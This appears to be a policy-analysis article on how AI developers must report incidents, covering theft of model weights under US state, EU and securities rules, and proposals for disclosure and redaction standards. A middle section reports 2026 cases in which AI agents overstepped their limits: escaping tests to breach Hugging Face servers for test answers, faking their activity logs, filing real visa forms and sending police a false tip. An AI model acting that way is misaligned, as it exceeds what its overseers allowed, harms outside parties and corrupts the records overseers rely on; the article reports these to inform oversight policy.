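New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and their theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release or escape. The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be injured. A large developer would have had 72 hours to report it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

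Under that wording, a company could have argued that the theft didn't demonstrate an increased risk because the thief lacked the chips to run the model. Still, it would have had to consider the question within three days, and the theft of a complete set of weights from a leading model would probably have qualified.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language taken almost word for word from California's law. Under this change, developers would have to report most incidents only after harm had occurred, as Lapowsky noted in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act…*.

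City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators got Hochul to keep the 72-hour deadline, instead of the 15 days she had proposed, and the duty to report on a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. But the amendment she signed in March 2026 adopted California's definition of an incident, which counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury. This means developers must report far fewer thefts.

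Hochul's reason for changing the bill, given in her approval message, was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", which two careful lawyers could easily read differently. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the patchwork of state rules and gave companies clearer expectations. Berman and Oberfield say that technology companies lobbied aggressively and succeeded in limiting reporting to more egregious acts.

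These reasons support a clear, uniform definition, but they don't justify leaving out thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone. "Somebody copied the weights without permission" is more specific than either version and easier to apply than a test that requires tracing an injury to a stolen file.

New York's Department of Financial Services could probably use its rulemaking power to ask for fuller reports, since the amended law mentions information after a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It's less clear that the department could require reports of thefts that the legislature had removed from the definition of such an incident.

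### One theft under each set of rules

Suppose an intruder copies the complete weights of a leading model on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer's security team discovers the theft on Thursday 4 March, and nobody has been harmed. The developer is large, has signed the EU Code and is listed on a US stock exchange. On Wednesday 10 March, its managers decide that the theft is material, meaning important to investors.

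| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Time allowed | Report due on this theft? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | No |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | No |
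| New York's original text | The developer learns of the incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe it occurred | 72 hours | Probably, by Sunday 7 March |
| EU Code | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Yes, by Tuesday 9 March |
| US securities rule | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material | 4 business days | Yes, by Tuesday 16 March |

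The EU's five-day deadline appears to cover the theft of a model, although its wording is slightly awkward. It refers to the model's "involvement" in a breach, and here the model was only the thing stolen. But the Code's glossary defines exfiltration to include access or transfer by any unauthorised person, and Kodama and Chen list exfiltration under the five-day deadline. Reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the EU duty, so if an alert on 3 March gave the team good grounds to suspect a theft, the AI Office could argue that the five days began then.

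The securities rule would require a report in this case, but it's a poor substitute for a safety rule. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that it covers public companies and applies only if the company decides an incident is material to investors. A privately owned developer has no such duty. A company with a large search or advertising business might reasonably decide losing one model won't much affect its finances, even if the model could help someone attack a power grid. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, but weights aren't personal data in the ordinary sense, and a thief can take them without touching any customer records.

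Now suppose that on 1 September, someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital, and patients are injured. The theft has now become a critical safety incident, six months after it happened. But California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which presumably means learning both that people were injured and that the attacker used the stolen copy. The copy runs on someone else's computers and sends nothing back to the developer, so if investigators never identify the model, the developer may never have to report the theft.

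Every frontier developer has a duty to report, but in California and New York the fines for failing to do so apply only to large ones. A company with a powerful model and $400 million in revenue could break the rule without facing these fines.

### A short plain statement, or a root cause

When a state report is due, it needs very little. The developer gives the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and, on the states' reporting forms, whether it was associated with internal use of the model. In the hospital case, this might be enough:

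"On 1 March 2027, an unauthorised person copied the weights of our model. On 1 September, an attacker used them against a hospital, and patients suffered injuries. The incident was not associated with internal use."

An official who received this would know that something serious had happened but not how capable the model was or whether the intruder still had access. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but the state laws don't require one.

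Under the EU Code, the first report on a serious incident must include, as far as the developer knows:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved, and what material shows its involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do in response
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer must send a final report that also analyses the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses. In the invented case, the first update would be due by 6 April. If the developer resolved the incident on 1 June, the final report would be due by 31 July. The developer would also have to keep its records for at least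 five years.

The securities filing covers the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations. Investors need that information, but the filing doesn't have to describe what a thief could do with the model.

The EU's list is by far the best of the three, but it is meant for incidents of every kind. Its root-cause item covers the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them. That makes sense if a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, but if an outside intruder stole the model, there may be no relevant output to describe.

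### What a theft report should add

The recipient of a theft report first needs to know how dangerous the stolen model is. The developer should name the exact version, attach that version's most recent test results on weapons and cyberattacks, and say whether it had safeguards trained in. Developers often keep a version with few safeguards for testing, and the theft of that version would be the most dangerous.

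The report should also say whether the thief can use the files. The danger is much smaller if the thief copied only two-thirds of the weights, or copied encrypted files without the key. The danger is greater if the thief also took the software that runs the model efficiently. The developer's engineers can estimate how many chips are needed to run the model, and officials may know which suspects have that many.

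Some details matter because other companies could be attacked next. If the intruder came in through a cloud supplier, software tool or contractor that several developers share, officials could warn the others the same day. The officials would need to know whether the route is still open, whether the suspect is an insider, and which other models were on the same system.

The developer should state how sure it is of each fact and how it knows. For example, logs that show 800 gigabytes leaving the storage system are strong evidence that someone copied the model. If an employee with access has resigned and won't return calls, that is a reason to check the logs, but it is not strong evidence of theft.

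An adequate first notice might read:

"We believe someone copied all the weights of our newest model between 1 and 3 March, using an engineer's stolen password. The files were not encrypted. This version has few safeguards, and in our tests it could find and exploit serious software flaws. We have closed the account but don't yet know how the intruder got the password. Please warn the other companies that use the same login supplier."

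The report would take less than half a page, and a security team would need most of that information to brief its own managers. New York and Illinois already use a 72-hour deadline for other incidents, which would be enough time to write it. A faster deadline would rarely stop the copying, which could be over in two hours, but it would give officials a better chance of tracing the files, seizing a server or warning likely targets before anyone uses the model.

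### Distillation needs a different report

None of the rules in force clearly requires a developer to report that somebody has distilled its model. The EU's definition of exfiltration covers weights and associated assets leaving "secure storage", whereas distillation uses answers that the developer itself sent out. New York's original bill came closer by listing "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a possible safety incident. This might have covered a large distillation campaign through fake accounts if the campaign demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

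The original bill also addressed distillation by treating a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. According to Lapowsky, this was meant to make the law cover companies like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models this way. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that the March 2026 amendment removed the clause. The clause would have usefully regulated the company making the copy, but officials wouldn't have learned from it which abilities the company was trying to copy.

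A 72-hour deadline is a poor fit for distillation, because a campaign may last months and each account may look like an ordinary customer who asks a lot of questions. It would make more sense for developers to file regular reports on the campaigns they detect, with the number of accounts and exchanges, the abilities targeted and the evidence linking the accounts to a company. An urgent report would be worthwhile if the questions focused on a dangerous ability, such as writing software exploits, or if a flaw had exposed reasoning traces the developer meant to hide.

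### Early reports can be wrong, and can warn the thief

Three days after a break-in, the security team may still not know what the intruder took. Logs can be incomplete, and an unusual transfer may turn out to be an engineer's backup. A developer that must report within 72 hours will sometimes get facts wrong, and officials may waste time on false alarms or come to ignore the reports.

A standard can reduce these drawbacks without allowing much more time. The Code lets developers record which facts they don't yet have and states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, so a developer has less reason to delay while its lawyers perfect the wording. The standard should also require corrections, which the state laws leave optional. Reasonable belief is a sensible threshold for reporting, since it excludes the hundreds of odd alerts that a large network produces but doesn't let a company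 wait until its investigation is complete. Hochul's original proposal required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place, which a company might never be able to establish if the theft was well hidden.

The worry about warning the thief is more serious. An insider who learns of an investigation could destroy evidence, hand the files to a buyer or leave the country. But this is mainly a reason not to publish early. Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from the states' public-records laws, and reports under the Code go to authorities bound by confidentiality. Telling a few officials adds some risk of a leak, but they may be able to do things the company can't, such as arrest a suspect at an airport.

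The securities rule is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because its purpose is to inform investors. In the invented case, the company would have to disclose the theft publicly by 16 March, whether or not it had found the intruder. Telling the authorities first would give them at least a week to act before the filing appears, which is another reason to do so.

A report that explains exactly how a thief got through a developer's defences would also help an attacker who broke into the regulator. The first notice doesn't need that much detail. In it, the developer can name the shared supplier and say that the route the thief used is closed, and it can show officials the technical evidence on its own premises.

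### What developers disclose about their security

The state laws also require large developers to describe their defences against theft in advance. In California, a developer must explain in its published framework how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The phrase presumably covers a model that customers can use but can't download, since its weights remain unreleased, though a narrower reading is possible. As with testing, a developer can be fined for breaking its own commitments, which gives it a reason to keep them vague.

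New York's amended law requires developers to describe their cybersecurity measures in "detail", a word legislators added to California's text, according to City & State. But the amendment dropped the original bill's requirement to describe protections against "sophisticated actors". Illinois will require a similar account from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

The EU Code goes further. A developer must set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, the ten-person outside group described above, and any other attackers the developer expects. In its confidential Model Report, the developer describes every security measure and how these measures meet the goal, including how far they match outside guidance such as a RAND report on securing model weights. If it departs from a measure the Code lists, it must explain how the alternative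 achieves the same purpose.

The ten-person group is only a minimum, and a foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million. The AI Office should ask any developer that leaves such services out of its security goal why it doesn't expect an attack from one. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if somebody can already download a more capable one. That is reasonable because a thief would gain little from the weaker model, but the commitment will stop covering a developer's older models as downloadable models improve.

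Readers would learn more from a few specific facts than from a claim of "industry-leading access controls," which almost any company could make. The developer could report how many people can copy a complete set of weights, whether any of them could do it alone, and whether an outside team has tried to steal the weights and how far it got. It could also report the daily limit on data leaving the storage system. These facts would give an attacker little help. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder would need 80 days to remove an 800-gigabyte model, and the security team would have a fair chance of noticing.

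The time a developer would take to notice a theft is also worth disclosing. All the state and EU deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company with poor monitoring can report a theft months late, or never, without breaking the reporting rule. A developer could run drills in which a trusted employee tries to copy a dummy file the size of the real weights, then tell the regulator how many attempts its staff caught and how many hours each took to detect.

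## Should developers report near misses and unauthorized acts by their own models?

Most of the alarming events that AI developers disclosed in 2026 involved the developers' own models rather than thieves. The models broke into other companies' computers or sent false information to public bodies without being told to, usually during tests. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no such breakout had clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois.

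### The breach of Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own. Some escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other notes, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

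The public learned of the breach from OpenAI's announcement in July. OpenAI later published a technical report and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, so the main remaining ground for requiring a report was the law's item on deception. The exemption for deception tests arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills, but officials would still have needed to find that the faked logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but this attack, by 700 agents on another company, was not routine.

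After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). According to California officials, OpenAI had not been required to report the hack.

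OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required a report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Under the Commission's guidance, cybersecurity breaches also count, but that guidance isn't binding. However, OpenAI has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The Code's five-day rule on serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case well, so OpenAI would have struggled to justify saying nothing.

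The company also filed an EU report on a German wiki that its agents had hijacked in May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident did no damage, and Reuters was the first to report it publicly.

### What Anthropic disclosed, and how late

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases to a misconfigured test environment, run by another company, that gave the models internet access. Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but it overlooked a separate batch. It found that batch in August while compiling material for METR, and a scan revealed a fourth case, from January, according to SecurityWeek.

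In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases. It had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

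According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, in July another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned what had happened in early October. The police complained about the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most. Reports should therefore give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that officials can see which developers are slow to notice incidents.

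Other developers knew about an incident and delayed reporting it. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

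### The White House demand

On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, responded sharply to Anthropic's disclosures that month. It said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalty. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

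*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that misrepresent their products' safety. Merken and Scarcella note that such misrepresentation could include concealing known weaknesses. That gives developers some reason to comply, but a much weaker one than a fine for failing to report would.

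In mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that made such an incident imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

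By December, the administration was trying to encourage reports by reducing the legal risk. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), citing Bloomberg, described a presidential memo that gives agencies 12 months to limit liability for people and companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. Companies would still be responsible for dealing with an incident and preventing another.

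### GovAI's seven recommendations

The federal practices are voluntary. In September, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommended seven changes to the rules that bind developers. It observed that the public had learned of recent incidents only from researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

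GovAI would require developers to report near misses. If they had to report only incidents that caused harm, what got reported would depend partly on luck. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done far more damage in a hospital's network, but the failure inside OpenAI would have been the same, and other developers need to learn about that failure.

The brief would also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Several of the worst events of 2026 happened in tests, before any customer was involved. Developers often switch off some safeguards for tests, as Anthropic did in its cybersecurity tests, so testing can be riskier than ordinary use.

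GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood shows why these should be compulsory. The investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They still produced useful findings about the agents, but they couldn't establish what the company knew and when. An investigator appointed by a regulator could choose which dates and questions to examine as evidence emerged.

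Without a more reliable way to trace an agent to its developer, a company that sees a strange login can't tell whether to call the police or an AI developer, or which developer to call. Developers could keep records of the network addresses their test agents use and check them when a victim asks. The records need to come from equipment the agents can't alter, because an agent that fakes its logs may also hide where it came from.

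GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in until August, so it would have missed the case if it had deleted test transcripts after six months. The EU Code's five-year rule for incident records is little help if developers delete the evidence before they notice an incident. Keeping test transcripts for a year or two should be affordable. At a megabyte each, the 141,000 transcripts would fill 141 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. A standard could set a shorter period for customers' conversations, which raise privacy problems that test transcripts mostly don't.

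To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the legal consequences of reporting. It proposes a pilot because it isn't clear how much protection developers need before they will report things they could have hidden.

Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, officials would check that they had done it, and other companies would hear the lessons. Test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real systems within a few months of each other. A quick warning from one company could have led the others to check their own test environments. The official checks matter because a company under pressure to release a model may write a good plan and then postpone the fixes. EU rules don't require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons.

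### How aviation protects people who report

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, descends 1,000 feet too far and passes close to another aircraft. Nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody else notices. In the United States, the pilot can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. NASA staff remove the pilot's identity from the report and return the slip with the pilot's name.

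If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, the pilot can use the slip to prove that they reported it to NASA. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within 10 days, according to a comparison by TinyFish. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. In return, NASA learns about mistakes that would otherwise stay secret. If 30 pilots report misreading the same chart, somebody can redraw it before the error causes a collision.

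The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, credits much of aviation's safety record to this habit of studying what went wrong, but adds that AI differs in important ways. One difference is that there are only a few frontier developers, so removing the developer's name from a report doesn't hide much. Anyone reading about a model that filed 20 visa applications could probably work out whose it was.

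Developers also have less incentive to report than pilots do. A pilot is on the aircraft and has a strong reason to want the chart fixed. A developer that reports may lose sales or face a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. Pilots also usually know about a mistake at once, whereas Anthropic had to search a huge number of transcripts. Protection from fines won't lead a company to report incidents it hasn't looked for.

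Confidentiality can also conflict with the interests of victims. Hugging Face needed to know which servers the agents had entered, and the Philadelphia police needed to know that the tip was false, whereas passengers don't need a warning after their aircraft has landed safely. Developers should have to tell the people affected, whatever protection regulators give them.

Aviation's system is a better model for reports by individual employees. Like the pilot, an engineer who reports that a manager ignored a near miss could lose their job, and officials can protect them by keeping their name confidential. The European Commission has set up confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

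A legal duty seems more suitable for the companies than a voluntary channel. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a mandatory system, and groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. The two approaches can work together. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and considers roles for both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

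### Would companies be incriminating themselves?

A candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these facts are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face breach in the summer, and California sued OpenAI in November. The state might have sued anyway, since Hugging Face could have disclosed the breach itself, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the lawsuit followed the report.

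Kolt and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a reporting law should protect developers from liability arising from their participation. But if that protection covered all liability, a careless company could avoid compensating its victims by reporting the incident. A narrower rule would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence for a fine, while still letting them prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. It would not cover deliberate concealment or repeated failures, and victims could still seek compensation. As in aviation, it would protect only developers who reported soon after the incident, which would discourage delay.

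The December memo probably gives developers less protection than this. It tells federal agencies to review their own policies, which wouldn't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. A company deciding whether to report would have to consider those lawsuits too.

### A trigger that leaves out routine failures

Officials could easily receive so many reports that they might miss the few that matter. At the rates Anthropic gave for its internal monitoring, one company would send about 5.2 million reports a year if every flagged transcript were reportable, and about 2,600 if only transcripts that reached human reviewers were.

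A narrow trigger avoids this, but a vague one doesn't. The federal definition of a control incident depends on whether an action was "significant", and two honest companies could disagree about that. A more precise rule might read:

Developers should report an event if their model went beyond a limit its operator had set, without anyone telling it to, and by doing so affected, or gained the means to affect, either a real person or system outside the test or the developer's own model weights, training code or monitoring.

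Suppose a developer runs a cybersecurity test 10,000 times overnight and finds these events in the morning:

| What happened | Runs | Beyond a limit? | Means to affect something that matters? | Report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent tried to reach the internet, and the barrier held | 600 | No | No | No |
| The agent read an answer file it had been told to leave alone, inside the test environment | 40 | Yes | No | No |
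| The agent reached the internet and obtained a working password for a hospital's booking system, but the run ended before it logged in | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's law wouldn't require a report on the hospital case. A duty to report every unwanted act would produce 641 reports, and the one on the hospital case might go unread. The narrower rule would produce one report and require the developer to tell the hospital, which could change the password that day.

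The other 640 runs are still useful, so the developer could include their totals in its regular report on internal use. If attempts to reach the internet rose from 600 to 3,000 on the same test, officials would have a reason to ask what had changed.

The rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. It can't refer only to technical barriers, because the limit in the visa case was an instruction to use the practice form. The rule excludes cases where an outsider tricks a model into misbehaving, which need a separate report focused on the attacker. The federal practices make a similar distinction.

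A developer could try to avoid the rule by giving its model such broad permissions that nothing it did would count as unauthorized. To prevent this, the standard could treat other people's systems as off limits unless their owners have agreed to the test in writing.

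## Which information should be public, confidential or withheld?

In the example of the exposed hospital password, the hospital needs to know that day, the regulator needs to know that the exposure happened, and nobody outside the hospital needs the password itself. Most information a standard covers can be divided this way. A developer can publish a rough version of a fact, give officials a more detailed version and keep the most dangerous details on its own premises.

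### What each recipient can do

When information is public, customers can switch products, authors can sue, and voters can press for a stricter law, all without anyone's permission. Publication also makes it more likely that someone will spot a false statement. If a company says outside experts had 20 days to test a model when they had five, one of those experts may read the claim and know it is wrong. In a confidential report, the claim might go unchallenged because only officials who weren't there would read it. But a company can't take back what it has published, and thieves and competitors can read it too.

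A regulator can demand missing information, fine a company, bring in the police or compare reports from several developers. It can also warn every developer about a weak supplier without naming the company that was attacked. But if an agency receives a worrying report in confidence and does nothing, nobody outside will know.

Companies that build on the model need early warnings because they can change their own products. A company selling a medical chatbot can add a filter, postpone an update or switch the chatbot off, and it knows better than the developer how clinics use the chatbot. But a warning sent to 10,000 business customers is close to a public announcement, so it shouldn't contain anything that would help an attacker.

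Vetted experts, such as virologists and security researchers, can judge technical evidence that most officials can't. But they can't order changes, and they often depend on the developer for access. They should be free to report serious findings to the regulator, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids it.

### A scheme that sorts reports by recipient

The 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues divides safety information into three categories and gives the most commercially sensitive one only to governments.

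| Category | Examples | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, data, reward functions, how people use the model | Government |
| Risks and harms | Red-team results, incidents, near misses, signs of dangerous abilities | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, staff screening | Government, other developers, independent experts |

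Different agencies could receive different reports. For example, reports on hacking could go to a cybersecurity agency and reports on pathogens to a biosecurity agency. Kolt and colleagues say a government body should be able to protect, understand and act on the information, and should be independent enough to do so impartially. They acknowledge that governments would need time and skilled staff to meet these conditions.

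The scheme tries to address four worries that might keep developers from taking part. To protect commercial secrets, an incident report would describe the dangerous use but omit the model's architecture, data and training methods. To protect reputations, other developers and experts could receive some reports without the company's name, though the government would still know which company it was. Legal protection would reduce the fear of lawsuits. Developers may also worry that competitors won't take part, so only those that contribute information would receive any. Developers could also pay a deposit in advance and get it back gradually as long as they participated in good faith.

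Excluding companies that don't contribute makes sense in a voluntary scheme, since they could otherwise benefit without taking the risk, but it would be a bad rule for urgent warnings. If thieves broke into one developer's systems through a login supplier, a small developer outside the scheme that used the same supplier would also need to know. A theft of its model could harm people who had no say in whether it joined.

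The categories also overlap, as Kolt and colleagues admit. In their biology example, only the government would see the list of biology papers used in training. But decisions about whether to include dangerous papers count as mitigations, so competitors would see those and could infer part of the list. Their cybersecurity example would give other developers complete reports on thefts of weights. That seems like too much, because a competitor needs to know which supplier or software flaw let the thief in, but not every detail of another company's defences. Belfield adds that competitors who exchange commercially sensitive information directly may breach competition law, and suggests passing it through a third party or the government.

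The scheme doesn't provide separate reports for the public or for companies that build on the models, so a disclosure standard would need to add both.

### How far the grounds for secrecy reach

Developers most often cite trade secrets. California law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken steps to keep secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). A successful mix of training stages could easily meet that definition. The number of hours testers spent attacking a model probably wouldn't, because a competitor couldn't use the number to build anything. Trade secrets also lose value with age. A training method might be very valuable in the month of release and worth little two years later, so a standard could require developers to publish some details after a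 delay instead of letting them keep those details secret permanently.

Protecting model weights is a good reason to keep the details of a developer's defences confidential. Belfield suggests that a developer publicly state whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and what steps it has taken. Limiting the detailed plan to the government seems right. But protecting the weights doesn't justify hiding how many people can copy them, or hiding a past theft after the investigation has ended.

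The risk of spreading hazardous knowledge justifies removing the wording of an attack or the text of a dangerous answer from a red-team report, but little else. California's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text published by AGORA, excludes risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form without an AI model. A standard could use a similar test for redactions, so that a developer couldn't black out information that is already in textbooks. The test should apply to the answer as a whole, because a model might combine harmless-looking facts from 50 sources into a workable plan.

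Protecting personal data usually justifies removing names, but not withholding whole documents. A transcript might contain a user's medical history, and a red-team report might identify the virologists who took part. The developer can remove those details and still report what happened. For the user in the transcript, however, privacy is a reason to disclose more.

Developers shouldn't be allowed to withhold information because they fear legal liability, and the redaction rules in California and Illinois don't list this as a ground. If they did, a developer could remove the facts that suggested it had been careless. A harder problem, raised by Kolt and colleagues, is that a company required to disclose its test results may test less thoroughly. A minimum testing requirement would help, as would limited protection for developers that report incidents early.

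National security is a strong reason to withhold information when a test uses classified material, such as nuclear weapon designs. An American developer might then be able to show the result to a US agency but not to the EU's AI Office. The reason is weaker when a company decides for itself what national security requires, as California's law allows, because most companies aren't well placed to judge. A standard could require a government agency to confirm the claim.

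### Redactions under the state laws

In California, a developer can redact its published framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Illinois will have much the same rule for transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster.

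A developer might try to comply by writing, "We have removed confidential information to protect our trade secrets." This would be more useful:

"We have removed two paragraphs on how our filter recognises questions about viruses, because they would help somebody get around it. The removed text contains no test results."

A reader of the second notice knows what kind of information is missing and can judge whether the reason makes sense.

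The rule's main weakness is that nobody outside the company has to see the removed text. The developer must keep it, presumably so that the attorney general can demand it in an investigation, but something has to prompt the investigation first. Illinois has the same problem with its audits. Large developers will publish a redacted copy of each audit report and send the state the same version, so the officials who enforce the law may never see the auditor's full findings.

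Five years may also be too short. Under the Illinois rule, a developer that released a model in January 2028 could delete the unredacted transparency report in January 2033, even if customers were still using the model. Developers must keep unredacted audit reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, which is a better rule for all of these documents.

Officials could discourage unjustified redactions by checking a random sample of each developer's redactions. If a developer made 60 redactions and 12 were unjustified, an official who compared 10 random ones with the full text would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 12. The developer could show the official those passages on its own premises, so the state wouldn't have to store them.

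### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The most important US court case about these limits concerns AB 2013, California's training-data law. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). It claimed that the law was unconstitutional because it was too vague, compelled the company to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and destroyed its property without compensation by forcing it to publish trade secrets. The day after suing, xAI posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but maintained that full compliance would require more.

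On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had mostly made general claims about the industry. PPC Land reports that the company hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It had also acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. A regulator could ask any developer that redacts a trade secret whether its data differs from other companies' in these ways.

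The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Courts are usually more willing to allow disclosure rules for commercial speech, and Bernal thought the law probably fell into that category because the summaries help people choose between products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. In the order, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Someone might, for example, check whether a model had trained on certain medical data. But the judge also thought further evidence might show that the summaries have limited use, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim.

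Bernal found that the law was probably not too vague, because its list of topics made it clear enough, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

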